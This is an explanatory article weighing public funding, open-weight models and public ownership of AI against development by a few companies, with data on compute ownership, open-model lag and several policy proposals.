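# Public funding and wide access to AI, compared with development by a few companies

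## What is being spread or concentrated

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) relies largely on general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, images and code and can then write, translate, program or answer questions. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the frontier models, which are the most capable at any given time. Some governments, universities, foundations and firms want public or grant money to pay for research, training and computing so that many more people can build with AI. Others would leave development to companies large enough to pay for it. In this dispute, diffusion means the spread of a technology's use across firms, people and countries, as distinct from its invention. Concentration means control of capable models, computing power, talent or revenue by a few organisations.

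People who argue about "democratising AI" often mean different things by it. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and three colleagues (2023) found companies using the phrase for four aims: wider use, wider participation in development, shared profits, and a public say in governance. (Two of the five worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and one at Google DeepMind.) These aims can conflict. For example, if the public decides to restrict a dangerous system, fewer people can build with it.

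For questions of public money a slightly different division works better, because "development" lumps together two activities with wildly different costs:

- The ability to train frontier models takes chips, data, specialist staff and a great deal of capital.
- Access to finished models can take no more than an account or a download.
- The skill to build applications is the know-how that turns a model into something a clinic or a tax office can use.
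- Ownership of the profits is a matter of who holds the companies, chips and data centres that earn them.

Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of Microsoft, which sells AI services, has said that it would be a failure if a handful of West Coast companies took most of the value. That could happen even in a country with excellent access to models. For Seger and colleagues, governance concerns who makes the decisions about all four.

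### Training, running and adapting a model

A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly run data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights to reduce it. Developers have trained leading models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in runs of more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing part of recent progress to such techniques.

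Running a trained model, called inference, takes very little computing power per question, but the total is large when many people use the model. OpenAI serves around a billion people. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the company used about half of its computing power in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, and OpenAI has funded one of its benchmarks.

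Adapting a model means changing it for a purpose, usually by fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training on specialised data. Fairly small organisations can do this. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* compared three downloadable models on records from a Swiss hospital. After fine-tuning, the smallest model wrote better German discharge notes than larger models that had not been fine-tuned. The physicians who graded the notes often disagreed with one another, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

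How outsiders can use a model depends on what its developer releases. People can use a closed model only through the developer's service or an approved host, often through an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The developer can charge for use, monitor it, or cut off a user's access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, though its training data and code may stay private. A fully open release also includes the data and code, so others could in principle repeat the training.

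Some intermediate arrangements have not lasted. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to academic researchers and others case by case. Seger and colleagues recount that a week later someone had leaked the weights for anyone to download.

Fully open releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the standard open-source definition requires. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, favours open models, so the finding does not suit it. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025, of which 80 came without training code and 4 came with code under an open-source licence. A Swiss public consortium has gone further than most developers by releasing the weights, data and training code of a national model it trained on public supercomputers.

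### One hospital, four answers

The four things are clearly separate at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025), by Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, who work at the hospital and at the Université catholique de Louvain, describes an assistant that the hospital built into its patient-record software. The assistant runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a $400,000 server with eight Nvidia chips. When a doctor asks a question, the software sends it to the model with the relevant parts of the patient's file and, where needed, hospital guidelines and medical literature. The hospital uses the weights as Alibaba published them, and no patient data leave its network. After a pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened the assistant to all its clinicians,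 and 1,028 people used it over five months. The study did not test whether doctors saved time or patients did better.

This hospital had gained access to a capable model, but not the ability to train one. Epoch AI estimates that training the model's July 2025 version took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Each of the hospital's chips can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At its theoretical peak, the server would need about 19 years to repeat the training, and it would take longer in practice because real training runs fall well short of peak.

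The skill needed to apply AI models is unevenly spread. Saint-Luc had people who could connect the model to the record system, convert untidy PDF files and keep the setup secure. A hospital without such staff would have to hire them or buy a finished product. Griot and colleagues think that a smaller model on hardware costing under $50,000 would do for many of the same tasks. That would lower the cost of the hardware, but a hospital would still need the staff. Developers elsewhere reported similar trouble in a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData. Projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than projects with closed ones, which Mozilla blames on tooling rather than on the models' abilities.

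As for profits, Alibaba gave the weights away, and the hospital's money bought a server full of Nvidia's chips.

### From universities to companies

Universities did much of the groundwork for today's AI in a research system that relied heavily on public funds. In 2012 a University of Toronto team used two consumer graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of investment. When the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, appeared in 2017, most of its inventors worked at Google. Stanford HAI counts 191 notable models from Google between 2014 and 2025, and 26 each from Stanford and Tsinghua, the most prolific universities.

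Companies also became more guarded as they pulled ahead. The number of models available only through an API has climbed steadily since 2020. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any; by 2023, developers were withholding the code for most. BigScience was a public effort in the other direction. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated it, the French government funded it, and more than 1,000 volunteers came together to build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats BLOOM's use of publicly granted supercomputers as an example of a model held in common. BLOOM did not start a trend at the frontier, and Epoch AI identified no notable models from academia for 2024.

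Much of this is due to money. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that US government funding for non-defence academic AI research was $1.5 billion, the same amount that Google spent on a single laboratory, DeepMind. The compute used for notable models has doubled about every five months. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), which argues on behalf of academic researchers, cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time, half as many as the Brussels hospital has in its one server. In the same survey, 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Public programmes help, but on a far smaller scale than that of the companies.

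*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, found a deepening divide between institutions and unusually little joint work between universities and companies.

### Who makes the models and who owns the chips

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6 percent, by Stanford HAI's count. Companies and universities jointly made five, academia alone made one, and other bodies made two. The count uses a list from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models by hand for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or heavy citation. The figure therefore describes prominent models, not AI work in general, which includes the 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

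The 91.6 percent can also overstate concentration, because it is the share of a whole sector, which can contain hundreds of rivals. Counts for single organisations measure concentration more directly. OpenAI made 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, so these three companies made 44 percent of the total.

Ownership of compute is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself. Further up the supply chain, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

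These estimates count chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work. The ownership figures are based on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and leave out chips smuggled into China.

Two of the best-known AI developers own hardly any of the chips they use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025.

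| Developer | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents from Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

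The five middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports for the whole world. The rest serves other cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, Chinese companies and other users. Epoch AI also judged in May 2026 that most AI compute probably did not go to the top laboratories yet, though their share could grow a lot within a few years. For now, compute is most concentrated among the companies that own computing capacity and rent it out. Google is one of these companies, and it also develops its own AI and supplies its competitor Anthropic.

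### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Access to finished models has spread much further than any of this. It is usually measured by the lag between a closed model reaching some level of ability and the release of an equally capable model that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate.

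The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model released so far and found the latest date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This test is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's central score must exceed the older leader's. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

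Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from different data. It used measurements by the evaluation group METR of the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models on Mozilla's fit, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). The gap changes with each round of releases, and on 1 September it was five points on Epoch AI's index.

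But four months is probably the low end. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured how long open models took to match each score a closed model had reached. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on. The most likely explanation is that makers of open models tune them more heavily to the public tests. Some of the difference may come from the testing rather than the models, since testers often run open models through outside hosts that can degrade them slightly, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private tests. Still, Epoch AI expects its own figure to understate the gap, because open models do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's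 AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months for models up to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, which is within that range.

A short lag does not mean that many organisations can train such models. OpenRouter is a service that routes requests to many developers' models. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but a handful of companies, most of them in China, will decide whether to release the next generation on the same terms.

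## The case for public money in AI research and training

Companies already put far more money into AI than governments do, so the better argument for public spending is that companies spend too little on particular kinds of work, above all on knowledge that other people can reuse. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, American economists who worked at the RAND Corporation, developed this argument, Nelson in a 1959 paper on basic science and Arrow in a 1962 paper on invention.

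### Why firms underinvest in reusable knowledge

Knowledge often costs much more to produce than to copy. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow imagined elaborate tests showing that some metal resists high heat. Every manufacturer who then uses the metal for that reason benefits from the tests, as does a rival inventor who goes on to try related metals, but no workable patent law could make all of them pay. Economists use the term "spillovers" for benefits that go to people other than those who paid for the research. Spillovers raise society's return on research without raising the return to the firm doing it, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998).

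Suppose a project costs 100 and would return 80 to the firm that runs it and 240 to society, including the firm's 80. The firm would lose 20, so it declines, and society misses out on a net gain of 240 − 100 = 140. A government could pay the whole 100 and publish the results, or pay the firm a little over 20 to go ahead. The second option costs taxpayers less, but the government would have to know the size of the firm's shortfall, which the firm has an incentive to exaggerate.

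The firm could also raise its own return by charging for the results or keeping them secret. That might lift the 80 above 100, but fewer people would use the results, so the 240 would fall. Arrow saw a basic difficulty here, because knowledge does the most good when it is free, but then nobody profits from producing it. He added that research is risky and that ideas are hard to sell, since buyers cannot judge an idea until they have seen it, and by then they do not need to pay for it. He expected the shortfall to be largest in basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research.

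Nelson also argued that universities and public laboratories are usually better places for basic research than companies, because they are more likely to publish everything they find. Almost fifty years later, in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of what he had written but dropped the idea that basic researchers work with little thought of practical use. He now counted computer science among the fields that seek deep understanding in order to solve practical problems. This makes the argument harder to apply to AI, because a funding agency cannot simply pay for "basic" research and leave the rest to companies. It has to judge whether others could reuse each project's results and whether a company would do the work anyway.

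Companies pay for some basic research. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises one reason given by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, that a firm may have to take part in a research community to keep up with it. But according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on US government support for computing, firms do less basic research than they would if they could collect all the benefits.

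The council also describes how competition can make firms spend too much. Reaching the market six months before a rival can be worth a great deal to a company and very little to its customers, so firms may race, duplicate each other's work and neglect other subjects. The council judged that firms still underinvest overall, but that governments should think harder about where their money goes. AI companies may well be overspending on the race to the next model. If so, the underinvestment argument gives little support for funding a public competitor to them, and more for funding work they neglect.

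### Work that AI companies have little reason to fund

A company that releases a carefully cleaned dataset helps its rivals, so it may keep the data private and leave them to repeat the work. Some of the most useful data is also scattered among institutions that cannot easily share it. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, gives the example of a rare complication that no single hospital sees often enough to build a model. He wants public agencies to pay for federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and sends out only the resulting changes to the model. Attackers can sometimes recover patient details from those changes, so he would require grant recipients to test for leaks. Klosowski could gain from such a programme because he founded Citrate Network, which works on federated learning.

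Companies will pay for safety research that makes their own products more reliable. They gain much less from a method that would mainly prevent accidents with a competitor's model, and they may lose from a study that finds a new danger in their own. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports evidence that industry's dominance has already affected what safety researchers study.

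The main obstacle to developing models for languages with few speakers is the small market. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) puts the cost of training a single large language model at up to $300–400 million, and recommends shared public computing that also serves poorer countries. Adapting an existing model costs far less, but for some languages even that may cost more than the total benefit to speakers. Supporters of public funding would then need another argument, such as equal treatment of citizens.

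Companies also keep some of their research to themselves. Technology companies have published less since the AI race intensified, according to Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025). *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) estimates that, because researchers move to top firms, about 1,000 fewer public AI papers appear each year, and 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers who move also patent more. Paper counts are a crude measure of knowledge, and much of the missing work presumably continues inside the firms, but other researchers cannot build on it.

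### Evaluation as a public good

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies the underinvestment argument to the tests used to compare AI models. A test question can tell the best models apart only if it is close to the limit of what they can do. It stops being useful once every good model can answer it, or if it leaks into training data, so test-makers have to keep writing harder questions, which takes scarce and expensive experts. On micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI, people earn more than in their usual jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

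In a simplified version of their model, V is a test's value to society and α is the fraction of V that its maker can capture. Society does best if spending on the test continues until another dollar adds one dollar to V. The maker stops sooner, when another dollar adds one dollar to αV. In the project that cost 100, the firm captured 80 of 240, or one third. A test-maker with that share would stop when another dollar would still add three dollars to V.

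The conclusion follows from the assumption that α is less than one. That assumption is plausible for a public test, because regulators, customers and rival developers can all rely on it without paying. But the pay data do not measure α. They show only that good question-writers are expensive, and they come from a company that sells such people's work.

Esposito and Zhang are more persuasive about who should pay for tests. If a company's sales or legal obligations depend on a test, the company has reason to steer it towards subjects in which its models do well. Even a well-funded test would be suspect if the companies being tested paid for it. Esposito and Zhang propose public or quasi-public funding, independent management and published methods. Questions in current use would stay secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

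### Education and shared tools

Better research does little for a hospital or small firm where nobody can apply it. Education and tooling (the shared software developers build with) limit how many people can use AI models. The arguments for funding them are separate.

An employer who trains someone cannot stop that person from taking the skill to a competitor, so employers have reason to train too few people. The National Research Council adds that much scientific knowledge never gets written down. Researchers learn it by working beside people who already have it, then carry it to their next job. On this view, public funding of university research partly subsidizes the companies that hire the graduates. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Chandar of Stanford and Frazier of the University of Texas are more worried about government. They fear that society will lose the expertise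 to govern AI if the people who understand it best all work for the companies.

These are mostly arguments for training researchers. The Brussels hospital that built its own assistant needed people who could connect a model to patient records, and people can learn to do that without a doctorate. A programme to train more developers would probably spend more on short courses and technical colleges than on research grants.

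Research can also produce free tools, and the computer scientist and investor Andy Konwinski describes an example on the website of the Laude Institute, a grant-making body he co-founded. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he worked with Matei Zaharia to improve Hadoop, an open-source system for processing large amounts of data, and they gave their improvements back to the project. That line of research led to Apache Spark, a free data-processing system, and then to the company Databricks. Spark saves work for everyone who uses it, including people who pay Databricks nothing.

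Companies have their own reasons to give tools away, since free tools can attract customers to paid services. Public money is therefore likely to add most when it funds upkeep, documentation and technical standards, which benefit a whole industry but may not repay any one firm. Mozilla found that projects with open models were less likely to reach production and blamed poor tooling, which suggests that this work needs more support.

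### Konwinski's research commons

Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (mid-2026) proposes a research commons that would give researchers from many institutions shared access to frontier-scale compute, state-of-the-art models and support staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He wants leading researchers to be able to work at the frontier without joining one of the few companies that now control access to it.

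Konwinski has a commercial stake in open research, which could supply him with both technology and start-ups to invest in. He co-founded Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity and is a venture capitalist at Laude Ventures. He is also spending $100 million of his own money through the Laude Institute, according to *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026).

He concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest AI companies, but he hopes that having fewer resources will push researchers towards new model designs, safety techniques and evaluations that richer laboratories overlook. "They fight in roads, we can fight in ditches," he told Heath. There is some precedent for this, as one of 15 teams with smaller Laude grants built a benchmark that Anthropic's chief executive mentioned in connection with the launch of Claude 4.

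This hope is in tension with the request for frontier-scale compute, because the commons needs less hardware if scarcity produces the good ideas. If some discoveries require the largest models, a commons with a smaller budget will miss them unless companies let it use their models, which would make it dependent on those companies. Konwinski also gives no budget and no rule for deciding whose projects would run.

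### Objections and replies

Public money may only replace private money. If the firm in the earlier example expected to earn 110 instead of 80, it would run the project anyway, and a grant of 100 would buy society nothing new. Public projects can also displace private ones by hiring the same specialists or renting the same chips. The National Research Council counters that public research tends to make private research more profitable, because companies learn from it which lines of research are worth pursuing. This argument is convincing for work that companies neglect, but less so for a public version of something they already sell. Finding out which effect is larger requires measuring the returns.

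Committees may also choose badly. Arrow himself cited the view of his RAND colleague Charles Hitch that governments avoid risky research and centralise too much. In a published comment on Arrow's paper, Hitch gave the example of US military aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense and the Army Air Corps tested them in flight. Later the Air Force chose from drawings and cost estimates, which gave companies a reason to promise too much, and it tended to favour the optimists. Research proposals are much like those drawings, because committees have to judge them before the work is done.

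Laude's Moonshots programme, to which the US National Science Foundation contributed $17.25 million, is a recent example in AI. The Laude Institute's *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026) reports that the first round drew 125 proposals. Eight teams won $250,000 each and the chance to compete for a $10 million laboratory, and another 17 received smaller grants. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that members of the selection committee were allowed to win. He counts 13 academics on the committee who were likely to have applied, of whom eight were on funded teams, one of them on two, while one proposal in five received money overall. The two rates are not strictly comparable, and the committee members may have been unusually strong applicants, but the arrangement makes it hard to tell whether that explains their success. Bak-Coleman, who has published on industry's influence over research,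 also thinks the topics suited technology companies, whose executives sat on the committee.

A funder could fix part of this by barring committee members from applying. Arrow suggested starting with a wide variety of projects and dropping the less promising ones as results come in, which the two rounds of Moonshots partly do. Corporate funders have biases too. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by big tech companies are cited more, but are more insular and rely more on recent work.

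Governments can be unreliable too. According to *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026), US agencies ended or froze nearly $3 billion in research grants in early 2025, affecting about 3,800 projects. Barely half of the 916 young biomedical scientists in the paper's survey still expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. Konwinski's mixture of funders would offer some protection against such cuts.

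Many researchers trained at public expense leave for companies. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, and that this gap has grown fivefold since 2001. Miserocchi and colleagues found that having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference raised an author's chance of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years, compared with similar authors whose papers were rejected.

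The National Research Council counts such moves as a benefit because they are one of the main ways new techniques reach industry. That view was easier to accept when companies published more and some researchers came back to teach. Zhang Yaqi (2026) reports in *Top US professors leave in numbers for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI giants* (in Chinese) that the Berkeley professor Joey Gonzalez expects most colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay there. Gonzalez said he would find it very hard to give up industry's research resources. If others feel the same way, shared compute might keep some researchers at universities that could never pay them enough to stay.

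Gifts from companies can make universities dependent on them. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academic researchers free use of its best models through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*). The offer helps researchers immediately and costs taxpayers nothing. But a laboratory that builds its methods around one company's models or donated cloud credits may find it expensive to switch when the offer ends, and may hesitate to criticise the donor. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) stresses that universities need enough capacity of their own to test companies' claims independently.

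*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends expanding public computing centres, such as those in the American NAIRR and European EuroHPC programmes, along with open standards, contracts that protect data and models, and software that can move between providers. These measures would make it easier to leave a cloud company, but they would not help researchers who want to study a closed model, since its developer would still decide who can.

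## The case for public models and public ownership

Grants and shared computing leave companies in charge of the leading models. Some people want the public to own part of the AI industry as well, and their proposals differ widely. A government could run its own AI service alongside private ones. A group of mid-sized countries could set up a joint company to compete with the American and Chinese leaders. Or a government could take shares in existing AI companies.

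| | Public option | Joint venture | Public shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | One government | Laboratories and companies from several countries | A government fund, beside private investors |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Member governments, investors and customers | Existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink |
| Who runs it | Public employees | The venture's managers | The present managers, with public votes and board members |
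| Who uses it | Agencies, researchers, firms and citizens | Customers, at first mostly in member countries | The companies' present customers |
| What it spreads | Capability and access | Capability, among the member countries | Profits and votes |

### A public option

A public option is a service that a government owns and runs in competition with private ones, as the US Postal Service competes with couriers. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, by law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House staffer Alex Pascal, argues for a public option for AI. They want the US government to build public data centres, train and host models in them, organise public data for training and hire many more AI specialists. They also want it to regulate private AI companies like public utilities, which it could do without building anything.

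Their main worry is that a government that gets all its AI from a few dominant companies depends on those companies' prices and priorities. Public data centres would only partly reduce that dependence, because the government would still have to buy chips in a hardware market that Sitaraman and Pascal describe as a monopoly or close to one.

Sitaraman and Pascal think staff matter as much as machines. Federal agencies have long contracted out technical work, and the two blame this for high fees, lost expertise and the failed launch of the government's health-insurance website. Staff who can build an AI system can also judge a contractor's offer.

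Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and Harvard fellow, focuses more on who makes the decisions. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, an essay on his website, he compares a public model to roads and the postal service. An accountable agency would decide whether to train on copyrighted works, how to share out computing power when demand exceeds supply, and who may use the model for policing or medicine. Anyone could build on it, including large companies. In *Policy 101*, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir would let both governments and non-profit organisations run such systems.

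Schneier also expects a public model to set a baseline of price and quality that companies would have to match. This works only if customers would switch to the public model. One well behind the frontier would limit what companies could charge for routine work such as translation, but not for the hardest tasks. Open-weight models already have much the same effect on prices, because any host can offer them and compete. Schneier's argument about who decides is stronger than his argument about price.

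### Why free weights may not be enough

In the conference paper *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue that governments still have much to provide even if anyone can download capable weights. Ordinary open-source software runs on almost any computer at almost no cost, but a large model needs expensive chips for as long as people use it. It also needs people to adapt it to local languages and tasks, connect it to other software and keep it up to date. Tan and colleagues compare the situation to a library whose books are all free but so numerous that readers have to hire a private guide to find anything.

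The Brussels hospital paid for all of this itself. Tan and colleagues want public money to cover hosting, fine-tuning and data for organisations that could not pay for these themselves. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, already gives people free use of some public models on donated computers. Several of the paper's authors work for bodies that build or host open models, including LAION, AI Sweden and the Jülich Supercomputing Center, so their employers could gain from the funding they recommend.

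Upkeep may be the hardest part, because developers improve a model partly by seeing how people use it. A company with a popular chatbot collects its users' questions and corrections in one place. The users of an open-weight model are scattered across many hosts and private servers, so no one sees more than a fraction of their feedback. A public host could pool this feedback and share it with other developers. But some organisations choose open weights to keep their data private. The Brussels hospital, which lets no patient data leave its network, would probably contribute nothing.

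Tan and colleagues also compare downloads. In January 2026, a small version of Meta's Llama had about 6 million monthly downloads, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 170,000 for OLMo 3, two models from non-profit developers. LAION, a non-profit that trained on public supercomputers, had 14 million for its audio model CLAP. Tan and colleagues conclude that non-profit developers can match companies if they have public infrastructure. The download figures are weak evidence for this, because they measure popularity rather than quality, and CLAP is a small, specialised model that cost far less to train than a leading language model.

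Tan and colleagues argue that taxpayers should pay for a public model, even though commercial hosts already run open models cheaply, because companies can withdraw at any time. Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026, and Meta has reportedly shifted its attention to closed models. If a host closes, its customers can take the same weights to another, but if a developer stops releasing weights, no public or private host can supply the next version. Public hosting would therefore help people who can't afford a commercial host, but protection against a developer's change of policy requires public training.

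### An Airbus for AI

Training a competitive model costs more than most countries will spend alone. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and several European countries combine their efforts in one company. (Joshua Tan, the lead author of both papers, is research director of Metagov. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, supported his work on this one.) European aircraft makers faced a similar problem in the late 1960s. None could match the scale of the American manufacturers, so France, Germany and later Britain and Spain pooled money and expertise in Airbus. They also divided the work, with Britain building wings, for example, and Spain building tail sections.

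Tan and colleagues sharply criticise what countries do now. A government that spends $30 million on a public model or $500 million on a data centre remains far behind the leading laboratories. Its researchers usually lack the skills and risk capital to turn a model into a product, so few people use the result. If the government backs a private company instead, a foreign firm may buy it. The American chipmaker AMD bought the Finnish company Silo after Silo benefited from publicly funded supercomputers.

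Under the proposal, each country would contribute an existing company or laboratory, such as France's Mistral or Japan's RIKEN. The joint company would carry out the expensive first stage of training, share compute among its members and sell access through a single API. The members would adapt the model to their own languages and run it in their own data centres, much as national airlines operate aircraft that Airbus built. Governments could support the company by buying shares, promising in advance to use the service, or giving it access to public data and compute.

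This would let more countries train large models, though not necessarily more people within them. Tan and colleagues see open source as a way to produce models rather than as a business, and want the company to succeed by selling a good product. A Spanish firm might end up with an account much like the one it has with OpenAI today, but with a supplier that answers partly to Spain.

Tan and colleagues think that, as a first step, ten people could build a basic product on existing open models in three months, using 100,000 hours of chip time at a cost of about $150,000. If the chips were like those in the Brussels hospital's server and ran at their theoretical peak, they would do about a thirteenth of the computing that Alibaba used to train the hospital's model. Such a trial could show whether laboratories in different countries can work together and whether anyone wants the product, but not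 whether the laboratories can keep up with the developers of the most advanced models. The claim that a consortium would "immediately become a global contender" is therefore hard to believe.

The comparison with Airbus is also too favorable. A successful airliner can stay on sale for decades, which gives its maker time to recover from a slow start, whereas a leading AI model can lose its lead in months. If the partners in a joint AI project spend a year arguing over how to divide the training work, their model may be outdated by the time they finish it.

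### Shares in existing companies

OpenAI might have been a public project. Tan and colleagues quote its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that it had looked for public funding before it took investors' money and had found no interest. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that would give the US public half of OpenAI and of other large AI companies.

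The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) is a Senate bill that would impose a one-off tax, paid in new shares, on companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a government fund, halving everyone else's stake. If it later issued ten shares to staff or investors, it would owe the fund another ten. The bill would also require companies with other businesses to separate them from their AI operations within 90 days.

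Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would choose them from lists that congressional leaders supply, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would vote the fund's shares and put representatives on company boards. Those representatives would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so reduced profits. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block most shareholder decisions but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own proposals.

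Sanders argues that AI's value comes from humanity's accumulated writing, art and science, so the public should share in the wealth, as Alaskans do with their state's oil revenue. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. His arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people.

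Finding the cash for the payments is harder, because the fund could not sell its shares and the bill does not explain where the money would come from, according to Axios in *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). If the money came from dividends, companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion, because the other shareholders would be entitled to the same amount. Axios adds that many of those shareholders are pension funds and ordinary savers, who would already have lost half their stake.

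None of this would give anyone a better model to use. The bill has no provisions on access to models or compute, and the same companies would still own the chips and train the models. The commission could press them to release weights or lend computing power to universities, but it would not have to. The forced separation would change the industry more, though it would break up existing developers rather than add new ones. Google's AI business, for instance, might keep its chips but lose the advertising income that pays for them.

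The bill has almost no chance of becoming law. Sanders introduced it as S. 4825 on June 18, 2026, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee. In mid-August the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed one sponsor and no further action. A Republican Congress was unlikely to pass it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. In December 2026 the bill had only weeks left, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

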